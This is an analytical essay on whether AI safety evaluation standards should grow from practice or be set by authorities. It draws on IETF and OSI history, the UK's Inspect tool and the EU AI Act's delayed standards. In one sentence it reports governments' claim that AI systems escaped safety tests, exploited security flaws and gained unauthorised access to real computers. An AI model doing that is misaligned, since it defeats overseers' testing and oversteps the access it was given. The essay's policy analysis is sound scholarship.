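# Bottom-up and top-down routes to AI safety evaluation standards

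## What an evaluation standard is and how standards come about

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards stop it from doing harm. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests before a model is released. Some evaluations, called benchmarks, have a fixed set of questions and an answer key, like an exam. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its flaws. In an uplift study, volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society, and found no agreed terminology or set of methods.

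This matters because the EU's AI Act already obliges developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and companies decide on releases partly by test scores. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, holds back any model whose abilities reach a level it calls High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In 2026 OpenAI treated all three models of its GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Later that year it concluded, from test results and expert judgement, that it could not rule out the next level up, Critical, for cyber capabilities. Yet consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2026 alongside a draft guide. Somebody still has to settle the methods. The people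 who run the tests could do it once they have learned what works, or an authority could do it before bad practices become established.

### One test, and four things to standardise

Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to know whether it would help a novice with no laboratory experience grow a dangerous virus. The company can't test this with the real virus, so its staff write 100 multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting, such as which step went wrong if the cells in a dish have died. They first give the questions to science undergraduates, who average 60%. They then write down a rule that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a score of 60% or more will require further tests before release. The model scores 66%, so the company postpones the launch.

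The 60% line comes from a worked example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Picking the right answer from a list is much easier than assisting with real laboratory work, so a model that fails the test probably cannot assist with that work. A model that passes may or may not be able to, so the line is intended only to rule the ability out.

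Four parts of this story could each have a standard. One is the test protocol, which specifies which questions to ask and how many, how the staff word them, whether the safeguards are on, and who does the grading. Even the number of questions can change the decision. With 100 questions and a score of 66%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 100), or about 9 points. The model's true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 75%, so it could fall on either side of the line. With 400 questions, the same score has a margin of under 5 points, and the whole range, 61% to 71%, is above the line.

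The choice between computer and laboratory tasks affects the result even more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on biology problems solved at a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks in a real laboratory, on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were completed by 5.2% of those with AI models (four people) and 6.6% of those with only the internet (five people). With so few completions, the trial could not exclude a moderate benefit. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate put its advantage on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range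 from 0.74 to 2.62. The volunteers also used mid-2025 models, which are now well behind current ones. The two studies differ in more than their setting, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to protocol alone.

How a company reports its results is separate from how well it runs the test. A company could run an excellent test and then publish only one sentence saying that it found no cause for concern. McCaslin and colleagues drew up 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose, including the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the human comparison group, and whether the company fixed its threshold before or after it ran the test. A reader can mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. If a detail is dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party, who then vouches for it.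 McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a company can meet their standard with a highly flawed test, as long as it discloses enough for outsiders to see the flaws.

Test results also depend on how much access the evaluator has. If the company invites a third-party evaluator, an organisation that neither built the model nor uses it, to repeat the test on only the public version, the model may refuse a third of the questions. The low score will then reflect the model's safeguards rather than what it knows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three components: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer,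 and white-box access gives full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Time varies from none before release to more than 20 working days; Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their scheme partly because the code doesn't specify what that means. In practice, developers still decide how much access to give, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

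The last part is the pass mark, the score that triggers an action. In the example, it consists of the 60% line and the promise to delay. Without the promise, the line would not trigger anything. Experts told the Ada Lovelace Institute that evaluations did not always lead to meaningful changes in what companies did or released, a failure that a binding pass mark would address. Unlike the other parts, the pass mark is not a purely technical matter. Statisticians can work out how many questions a test needs, but a pass mark also requires a judgment about how much risk of a homemade virus is acceptable. A company that sets its own pass mark makes that judgment for people who had no say in it.

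### What counts as a standard, and how much force it has

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define a standard narrowly as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Roberts and Ziosi adopt that definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* but note that other scholars also count rules from business consortia and open-source communities. The wider sense is more useful for AI evaluation because many of the relevant texts come from companies, researchers and government institutes. In this sense, a standard is a documented, shared way of doing, reporting or judging something, whether voluntary or required.

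A test alone is not a standard. If five rivals adopt our company's 100 questions, the test becomes a popular benchmark, but nobody can compare the six companies' scores if each company prompts and grades differently. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, observe that people in other technical fields use evaluations to check things against standards that experts have already debated and agreed on. In AI the tests came first, and companies and officials now talk about them as if experts had already agreed on standards. Abdu and Jacobs think this gives developers' own tests authority they have not earned. One can accept the distinction between tests and standards and still doubt that people always blur it deliberately.

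Standards also differ in the authority behind them. A de facto standard has no authority except use, and newcomers adopt it because enough people already work that way. A voluntary consensus standard comes from a standards body, an organisation with a procedure for turning proposals into agreed texts. Under the US Office of Management and Budget's circular *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, such a procedure needs openness to interested parties, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and general agreement, which need not be unanimous. The circular directs federal agencies to use these standards instead of ones the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

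A commissioned standard exists because an authority ordered it. The main example is the harmonised standard, which European Union (EU) law defines as a European standard that a standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request, to help apply EU legislation. Compliance is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). A company that does not follow the standard must show in some other way that it meets the requirement. Companies have this choice unless the law itself requires them to follow a standard. Legislators often create such an obligation by citing an existing text, which, as Roberts and Ziosi describe, makes a voluntary standard mandatory without changing its wording.

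### Three routes

How much force a standard has today reveals little about how it came into being. Three questions help to sort the histories.

| Route | Does use precede the text? | Who writes the text? | Can anyone compel its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | Yes; the text records what worked | People who already use the method | No |
| Top-down | No; practice has not settled | A body that an authority picks or asks | Usually, by law or through a legal advantage |
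| Staged | Yes | Practitioners at first, then a standards body or regulator | Not at first; a legal duty follows later |

Few cases fit neatly into one row. Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind (2017), in *Multi-mode standardisation*, distinguish standards made by committees, by markets and by governments, and expect major new technologies to involve all three at once. Standards written by governments are not always mandatory. Buthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, describes public agencies that each write a specification and then compete for users, much as firms would.

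AI evaluation already has cases along most of the spectrum. Near the bottom-up end, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, documented how its member firms conduct third-party assessments. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues has features of both routes. They wrote it because no widely used one existed, so the text came before the use, as on the top-down route, but they are researchers with no power to make anyone use it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links ten governments' efforts, is somewhere in the middle because its best-practice document comes from public institutions but binds nobody. NIST also combined the two routes. It proposed to draft a general standard for AI testing and then hand it to the ordinary standards process, where NIST would have no more say than any other contributor. It planned to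 leave out specific methods because they are still changing so fast. At the top-down end are the European standards for the AI Act, which the Commission ordered before the practice had settled.

### Five yardsticks

Which route works better depends on what one measures, and researchers have barely begun to measure. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a study for NIST, Lane (2026) found very little earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals. Most of that work was descriptive, and almost none of it covered emerging technologies such as AI. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from older fields, and it bears on five properties.

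Compliance is the share of those covered by a standard who do what it requires. Signing a pledge does not count as compliance. An outsider has to compare conduct with the text of the standard, for instance by grading every model report from a given year against the 28 reporting criteria. Lane sets out a comparison for testing whether the standard caused the good conduct. Suppose companies that adopt a reporting standard go from meeting 40% of the criteria to meeting 70%, while companies that do not adopt it go from 40% to 55%. Only 15 of the adopters' 30 percentage points of improvement are then attributed to the standard, since reporting was improving anyway. Even 15 may overstate its effect, because the firms that volunteer are often the ones that would have improved most without it.

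How quickly a standard comes about depends on both the time from the first formal proposal to the published text and the time from publication until most of the intended users follow it. A standard that is published within six months but never used has not been quick. For AI, the natural unit of comparison is the gap between model generations, because a protocol that appears after developers have moved on to a different kind of system is late, however quickly it was written.

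The quality of a test depends mainly on its validity, the degree to which it measures what its users take it to measure. Evaluators can check validity by comparing scores with a more direct measure of the risk. If novices with a high-scoring model do no better in the laboratory than novices with a low-scoring one, the 100 questions have poor validity for this purpose, however carefully the staff wrote them. Trials like that of Hong and colleagues provide the laboratory results for this comparison. It also helps to know whether two teams that follow the same protocol get the same score, though they can agree and both be measuring the wrong thing.

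Capture means that the people a standard should constrain, or some other interested party, control what it contains. The American circular offers a usable test: "no single interest dominating the decision-making". Researchers can count committee seats, votes and funding, but a company's presence is weak evidence of capture. AI companies employ many of the people who know how to run evaluations, and a committee without them would be short of expertise. Successive drafts are better evidence because they can show whose objections changed the text. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, so this evidence is hard to get.

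Lock-in occurs when people keep a standard because switching has serious drawbacks, even when a better one exists. An old standard isn't necessarily locked in, since it may have lasted because it is good. To measure lock-in convincingly, researchers have to show that the alternative is better and that people stay with the old standard because of those drawbacks. They can then count the years between the alternative's appearance and the switch. Our company would face this problem on a small scale. After testing four generations of models on the same 100 questions, it could not switch to a better set without losing the ability to compare new scores with all its earlier ones.

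## The case for letting practice lead, and the example of the internet

Mueller and Yoo (2025), two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, make the fullest argument for letting practice lead. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, they argue that AI should be governed mainly through voluntary standards, which companies, academics and civil society would write together in open standards bodies. They conclude that this approach is imperfect but better than government regulation as it actually works. Their argument covers all of AI, but they list tests of a model's robustness, security and bias first among the things to standardise.

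### Why practitioners should go first

Part of the argument is that the people who build and test AI systems are usually the first to see them fail, and learn by trial which fixes work. Government agencies struggle to hire such people, since a new PhD in AI can earn as much as $800,000 at a company. A few generalists would not be enough, because testing a driving system takes different expertise from testing one that makes medical diagnoses. The company with the 100 virus questions would have learned from its earlier models whether rewording a question changes the score, which an official could not tell from the published results alone.

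Mueller and Yoo also worry that early rules lock in early mistakes, because companies have to keep using a method written into law until the law changes, even if someone has since found a better one. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A few months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less training computation, and several commentators remarked that the threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect. But analysts have disputed how cheaply DeepSeek trained its models, and the bill included a way to update the threshold. A stronger objection is that the threshold counts only training computation, while developers can also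 improve a model by letting it reason for longer as it answers.

A regulator could set a result for companies to reach, such as a cap on a factory's emissions, and let them choose the methods. Mueller and Yoo doubt that this would work for AI, whose risks are hard to reduce to a few numbers. For evaluation, the difficulty is circular because a regulator needs a trusted test of danger to set a maximum level, and nobody has one yet.

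Mueller and Yoo would rather let rival standards run side by side until users show which they prefer, as happened in wireless networking. Wi-Fi, which had better range and speed, became the usual way to connect a device to a local network, though many people had expected Bluetooth to fill that role. Bluetooth came to be used for headsets and keyboards instead. Standards bodies also compete for participants. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, grew tired of the "endless philosophical rat holes" at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises the internet's protocols. He and several browser developers left to found the World Wide Web Consortium.

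In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) calls the result a market for approaches to governance and expects different industries to settle on different standards. He points to an engineering standard for automated driving that covers seven common scenarios rather than all of driving. It also separates 23 properties that an inspector can verify from six that only real-world use can demonstrate.

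With competition, some companies might run the virus test with multiple-choice questions while others watch novices work with the model, until laboratory trials show which method better predicts real danger. This helps only if companies then choose that method, and they might prefer the cheapest or the one that lets them release soonest. Mueller and Yoo concede that such a race to the bottom is possible, but they think companies will hold back for fear that weak standards could lead to regulation, that carelessness could lead to a negligence suit, and that the public could turn on a firm that passed over a stricter standard.

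Yoo adds that companies building products on somebody else's model want proof that it works, which creates a real incentive to test for reliability. The incentive is much weaker for the virus test, because most of the people a homemade virus would harm are not customers of anyone in the supply chain.

The historical evidence has a similar gap. Yoo writes that private standards have generally been better than government standards, and cites a 1986 study of broadcasting and a 2001 book on high-technology industries. Both are mainly about products that have to work together, and neither covers safety tests.

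The most serious risk of waiting for practice to develop is that people may get hurt in the meantime. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that this makes it tempting to write safety standards in advance, but they argue that companies may ignore a standard nobody has tried, or may adopt it and feel safe when they are not. Their main evidence is the history of the internet.

### How the IETF makes a standard

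The IETF has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out the procedure the IETF still follows, with amendments. An engineer with an idea for, say, a new way for mail servers to reject spam writes it up and posts it as an Internet-Draft. The draft has no official status and lapses after six months unless the engineer posts a new version. A working group on email takes up the draft, argues about it on a public mailing list and revises it. When the group seems to have finished, its chair issues a last call for objections.

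The group then sends the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, the panel of area directors who must approve every standard. The panel announces another last call, this time to the whole IETF, and anyone can comment for at least two weeks. The panel judges the draft's technical quality and clarity, and may approve it, refuse it or put it in a different category. If the panel approves the draft, an editor publishes it as one of the Requests for Comments (RFCs), a numbered series that began in 1969. Anyone who thinks the working group ignored a sound objection can appeal to an area director, then to the whole panel, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the process. The whole process commonly takes years.

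The working group is not supposed to vote at any stage. In 1992 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, told an IETF meeting that its participants rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". The latter phrase became the organisation's motto. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that rough consensus requires the group to consider every technical objection and have a reason for any it overrules, but not to satisfy everyone who objected.

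In Resnick's first example, a hundred participants support a protocol, and a handful warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, however many people say the document is ready. In the second, five experts favour a well-tried algorithm, and a sixth prefers a new one. The sixth recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to write in support of the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for a technical reason and gets no reply. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the well-tried algorithm.

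At meetings the chair sometimes asks people to hum for one option or the other. This gives a sense of the room without a count, and it should start the discussion rather than end it. Resnick also warns against bargains in which two engineers each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, since the standard then keeps both flaws. He admits that much of what the IETF does has become indistinguishable from voting.

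If AI companies wrote evaluation standards this way, a single academic who showed that the answers to the virus questions had leaked online could delay a text that every company supported. The method also gives a lot of power to the chair, who has to decide whether the companies have answered the academic's objection or merely outnumber the academic.

The other half of the motto, running code, means that a working program counts for more than a design on paper. Under Bradner's 1996 rules, a new specification entered the system as a Proposed Standard, which usually needed no working program. To move up a level, it needed at least two programs that worked with each other and that separate teams had written from different code. This requirement covered every optional feature, and the working group had to delete any feature that two programs had not demonstrated. The highest level, Internet Standard,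 also required substantial experience in use.

Writing two separate programs from the same document tests the document as much as the idea. If teams that share only the text produce mail servers that can exchange messages, the text probably leaves out nothing important.

Few specifications got that far. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) merged the upper two levels and dropped the formal report on whether the programs worked together. A full Internet Standard still needs two independent programs, which must now be in wide use, and it must not contain unused features that make it much harder to build. The reform changed little. *Running code at IETF* (2021), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses, reports that of the 4,832 RFCs on the standards track, about 79% were Proposed Standards and only 2.5% belonged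 to a full Internet Standard.

Most internet standards have therefore never formally passed the test the IETF is famous for. Some working groups still ask for it, such as the one that handles routing between networks. But some makers of software for the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers, refuse to write code until the specification is published. In those cases the specification comes before the practice, as on the top-down route, although nobody can force the software makers to follow it.

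The IETF is now rewriting its rules. Salz and Bradner (2026), in a draft also called *The Internet Standards Process*, keep the two-program test for full Internet Standards. They also describe Proposed Standards as good enough to deploy on the internet, whereas the 1996 rules advised against using them anywhere that a failure would be disruptive. The draft is going through the same procedure as any protocol. In June 2026 the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein (2026) objected on the mailing list that the draft called for open discussion of working-group disputes only "where appropriate". A participant replied that the 1996 rules already allowed this, but Bernstein did not accept the answer. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page showed a later version in last call that July.

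### The contest between TCP/IP and OSI

In the 1970s and 1980s the large computer makers each had their own network protocols. A customer who bought one company's mainframe could not connect another company's terminals or printers to it, which let the makers charge higher prices. Two groups set out to design a common network that would work with any company's equipment.

One of them, funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, split the job between two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves small packets of data between networks without guaranteeing that they arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end, puts the packets back in order and has missing ones sent again. ARPANET, the agency's experimental network, switched to TCP/IP in January 1983. With DARPA funding, programmers at Berkeley built the protocols into the Unix operating system and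 distributed the result for almost nothing.

The other group, ISO and the IEC, took on a much larger project called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. Their committees agreed on a model that divided networking into seven layers, from the signals on the wire up to the program a person uses, and began writing standards for each. ISO normally waited for a technology to settle before standardising it, but Mueller and Yoo note that it made an exception for networks because some members wanted standards early. ISO published the seven-layer model in 1984, when TCP/IP had already been running on ARPANET for more than a year.

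The APNIC article attributes OSI's failure partly to compromise. The committees had two incompatible designs for the transport layer, which does roughly the job of TCP, and they put both into the standard, so two products could follow it and still be unable to communicate. The application standards were too confusing for programmers to implement reliably. Only fragments of OSI existed as working software, and it was doubtful that they worked together. A committee on a related technology, ATM, also compromised. Its members could not decide whether each packet should carry 32 or 64 bytes of data, so they chose 48, which didn't particularly suit anyone.

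Governments supported OSI anyway, and many required public agencies to buy OSI products. Agencies that needed a network bought TCP/IP products instead, and the companies selling them helped the agencies write justifications for exemptions from the requirement.

By 1992 the internet was outgrowing its system of addresses. The Internet Architecture Board proposed to base the next version of IP on part of OSI. IETF participants were furious, the board backed down, and the IETF reorganised itself and the board. Clark coined the motto during this quarrel. The engineers designed IPv6 instead, which has been slow to spread. OSI collapsed soon after the quarrel.

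Mueller and Yoo conclude that OSI's designers planned too much in advance and produced something more complicated than anyone needed, while the internet's engineers approved what they had seen working. The APNIC article supports this, but it comes from inside the internet community, and its author jokes about how well the OSI delegates must have dined.

### What Russell's history changes

In *Open Standards and the Digital Age* (2014), the historian Andrew Russell, whose earlier work Mueller and Yoo cite, gives a less flattering account of the winners. The designers of TCP/IP answered to a single funder, the American military. They could settle arguments among themselves because they did not need the agreement of IBM, foreign governments or national telephone companies. OSI's committees had to bring all of these interests together. Their process was in some ways more open, but that openness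 slowed them down and let companies with their own protocols to protect take part in designing the replacement.

TCP/IP also got its start by government order rather than free choice, when the Defense Department required ARPANET's sites to switch to it in 1983. Europeans who called the protocol "DoD IP", after the department's initials, had reason to be wary of a common network that one government controlled.

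These facts are hard to reconcile with the idea that users independently chose the better standard. A government paid for the research, ordered the first large-scale adoption and funded the free software that spread the protocols further. But governments also ordered their agencies to use OSI, and the agencies found ways to avoid it. One difference is that ARPANET's sites could install software that engineers had been testing for years, whereas the OSI purchasing rules required products that barely existed. The Defense Department was also giving orders about its own network, which is easier than telling a whole public sector what to buy.

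The history therefore supports a narrower claim than Mueller and Yoo's. An authority does better to require something that already works, but it can still play a large part. Even this claim rests on a single contest, whose winner was also nearly free and had a rich sponsor, so nobody can say how much the running code mattered by itself.

Internet standards also had an advantage that evaluation standards lack. A computer that uses the wrong protocol can't reach the others, so its owner has a selfish reason to adopt the common one. Mueller and Yoo accept that AI systems depend much less on uniformity. A company's model works just as well if the company tests it by a private method, but outsiders then have trouble comparing its results with a rival's.

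### Inspect, the nearest counterpart in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have something like Berkeley's free Unix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of its own tests with software called Inspect, which it released in May 2024 for anyone to use and modify. An evaluator writes a test as a program that specifies which tasks the model gets and how to score its answers. Inspect can run the same program on models from different companies, and it keeps a detailed log of each run. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour.

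Other evaluators have adopted Inspect voluntarily. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, tried it for three months and then retired its own software. Apollo was particularly interested in the secure sandboxes, where a model can act without touching real systems. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes improvements back. More than 240 people have contributed code. These examples come from AISI's own announcement, which contains no figures on how many evaluators use other software.

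AISI later published an Engineering Playbook covering the infrastructure that a testing team needs around Inspect. Its five parts are "Evaluate", on Inspect itself; "Isolate", on containing a model in proportion to the danger of the test; "Connect", on tracking and paying for calls to the companies that host the models; "Run", on the researchers' own machines and data; and "Scale", on the large computers needed to host the biggest downloadable models. A team can copy the whole arrangement or take one piece. AISI wrote the playbook after two years of building and using these tools, which is close to the bottom-up ideal of writing down what worked. It calls the playbook a snapshot and intends to keep revising it.

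Inspect fits less well with Mueller and Yoo's doubts about government expertise. A government institute released it, and a specialist firm dropped its own software in favour of it. Public money funded both Inspect and TCP/IP, but no ministry has ordered anyone to switch to Inspect, as one did with TCP/IP.

Inspect is standardising, through use, how evaluators write, run, score and record a test. If the company with the virus questions published its test as Inspect code, a rival could run the same questions with the same wording and grading.

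Users still make the other decisions. An evaluator chooses how many questions to ask and whether to leave the model's safeguards on, so two companies can both use Inspect and produce results that don't match. The logs contain much of what an outside reader would want to know, but no one has to publish them. The software can't give third-party evaluators access to a model before its release, and it doesn't determine whether 60% is the right threshold.

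Sharing one program also removes a safeguard in the IETF's rules. Evaluators who all run the same code will agree even if it contains a scoring mistake. To copy the IETF's check, two teams would have to write the virus test separately from the same protocol, run it on the same model and compare the scores. A match would show that the protocol was clear, but it would not prove the test valid in the way that exchanging a message proves that two mail servers work.

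## The case for designing standards first, and Europe's AI Act

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models before release. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They said that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real computers. They wanted qualified outside experts to assess each model, with enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate common standards. They also suggested that UN members consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

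Mueller and Yoo would have practitioners try methods and then write down the ones that worked. The signatories want testing to be required now, while evaluators still disagree about the tests.

### Why an authority might go first

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online introduction to the law, uses hiring as one example. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system rejected a job applicant, so the applicant may be unable to tell whether the decision was fair. The Commission accepts that existing laws offer some protection but considers them insufficient.

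The applicant also has no say in how the developer tests the system. The developer's customer is the employer, who may care more about screening CVs quickly than about the good candidates the software wrongly rejects. A standard that records what developers and their customers have found useful could leave out unfair rejections, and neither group would have much reason to notice.

An authority can require that someone represent the applicant when standards are written. The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the AI Act standards, to report on how they have involved small firms and civil society. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, worked on the first of these standards from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

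Competition is another reason to design standards first. The company with the 100 virus questions and its closest rival might both believe that an eight-week laboratory trial would be a better test. But if only one of them runs the trial, the other has the market to itself for eight weeks, so each may skip it even though both would accept a rule that bound them equally. Mueller and Yoo answer that companies restrain themselves partly because they fear regulation. That fear, however, depends on somebody being willing to regulate.

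A rule removes this problem only if it covers all the serious competitors. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The EU can still regulate some of these developers, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

Lawyers also want written standards because legal requirements can be vague. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, a category that includes CV-sorting software, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. A developer can't design a product around that word, and inspectors in two countries could interpret it differently. The European Commission presents harmonised standards as the remedy because they turn legal requirements into technical specifications, which gives companies legal certainty. If the law takes effect on a fixed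 date, somebody has to finish the specifications before then, even if evaluation practice hasn't settled.

This division of labour also partly addresses Mueller and Yoo's complaint that early rules lock in early mistakes. Legislators write only the general requirement, and engineers can later revise the standard without reopening the law. But this approach assumes that the engineers know enough to write the first version.

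### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They are free to refuse. The current request for AI, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects:

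- risk management
- the quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, meaning the procedure for checking that a system meets the law

Where applicable, the standards have to include testing methods and criteria that an inspector can verify objectively.

JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts apply to take part through a national standards body. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out where a draft departs from the law, but they don't write any of the text.

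When a draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for public enquiry, where anyone can comment. The committee revises the text in response to the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. If the standard passes, each national body must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

Publication alone gives a standard no special legal effect. The Commission first compares the standard with the AI Act, using an annex that matches each clause to the legal requirement it is meant to cover. If the match is good, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity, and an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to prove that the company falls short.

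The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. A developer of CV-sorting software who fully follows a quality management standard still has to show separately that the training data were good enough.

The Commission could have saved time by adopting international standards, and it says it prefers to use them where it can. It turned down ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious candidate for quality management, because its goals and definitions didn't match the AI Act's. European standards under the Act must protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and CEN and CENELEC may borrow from an international text only where it is compatible with that purpose.

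A more basic difficulty is the requirement that drafters reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as technical capability based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and accepted as good practice. Lift makers have that experience to draw on, but Adam Leon Smith, who runs a public tracker of the AI Act standards, points out that the Commission has asked for standards in areas of AI where no state of the art exists. In those areas, the drafters have to create the good practice they are supposed to record, roughly as OSI's committees had to.

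### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023 and asked for the standards by April 2025. The AI Act was still a proposal, so JTC 21 spent its first year interpreting a text that legislators were rewriting. The final version appeared in July 2024. Two months later, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed.

In April 2025 they said the standards would not be ready until 2026. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that the Commission might provide temporary alternatives (*EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). He also pointed out that the standards "are not mandatory" and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them.

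In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final law. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC, which had already said they needed until 2026, missed it.

The committee's secretariat explained the delay to EU governments that September in a presentation published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts involved were new to drafting standards. Smith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable from the start.

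Novelty can't be the whole explanation. Cement is an established technology, yet Europe's main cement standard, which Smith also mentions, has been under revision for more than a decade. In another of his examples, makers of radio equipment had cybersecurity duties but no harmonised standard for meeting them until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products.

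In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards, with measures set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups responsible for those drafts would then get them back "for information and final comments". A draft that did well in the public enquiry could also skip the formal vote and be published, and JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version.

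Both measures reduce the influence of people the process is supposed to include. An expert who had spent two years on a draft could lose control of it to a handful of colleagues at the last stage. A consumer group that found a serious flaw during the enquiry might see the standard published with the flaw still in it and a promise to consider it next time. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated debates among the committee's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He attributes them to a conflict between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

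CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. They aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026, but the law was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August that year.

The EU therefore postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026. According to the regulation, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The new dates, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The delays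 are 16 months and one year, respectively.

The postponement weakens one of the main reasons for designing standards first. The job applicant was supposed to be protected without waiting for the industry's practice to mature, but now has to wait for a committee to finish the standards. Regnier was right that the law could legally have taken effect without the standards, but once companies had been told that standards would show them how to comply, legislators were unwilling to let that happen. A defender of the European approach can still say that the law sets a date for the applicant's protection, even if that date has moved once, whereas the bottom-up route sets none.

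### Which standards and duties exist in December 2026

JTC 21 has finished one standard that the Commission has accepted, EN 18286 on quality management. The draft entered public enquiry in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026, almost three years and five months after the Commission's first request.

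EN 18286 changes rather little for evaluation, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "this standard changes everything". The standard covers how a company organises its work, including who is responsible for what, which documents the company keeps, how it controls changes to a system and how it reports serious incidents. The enquiry draft ran to more than 50 pages and gave about one page to verification and validation, the clause closest to evaluation. For more on fundamental rights, the draft referred readers to the risk-management standard, which was still a working draft.

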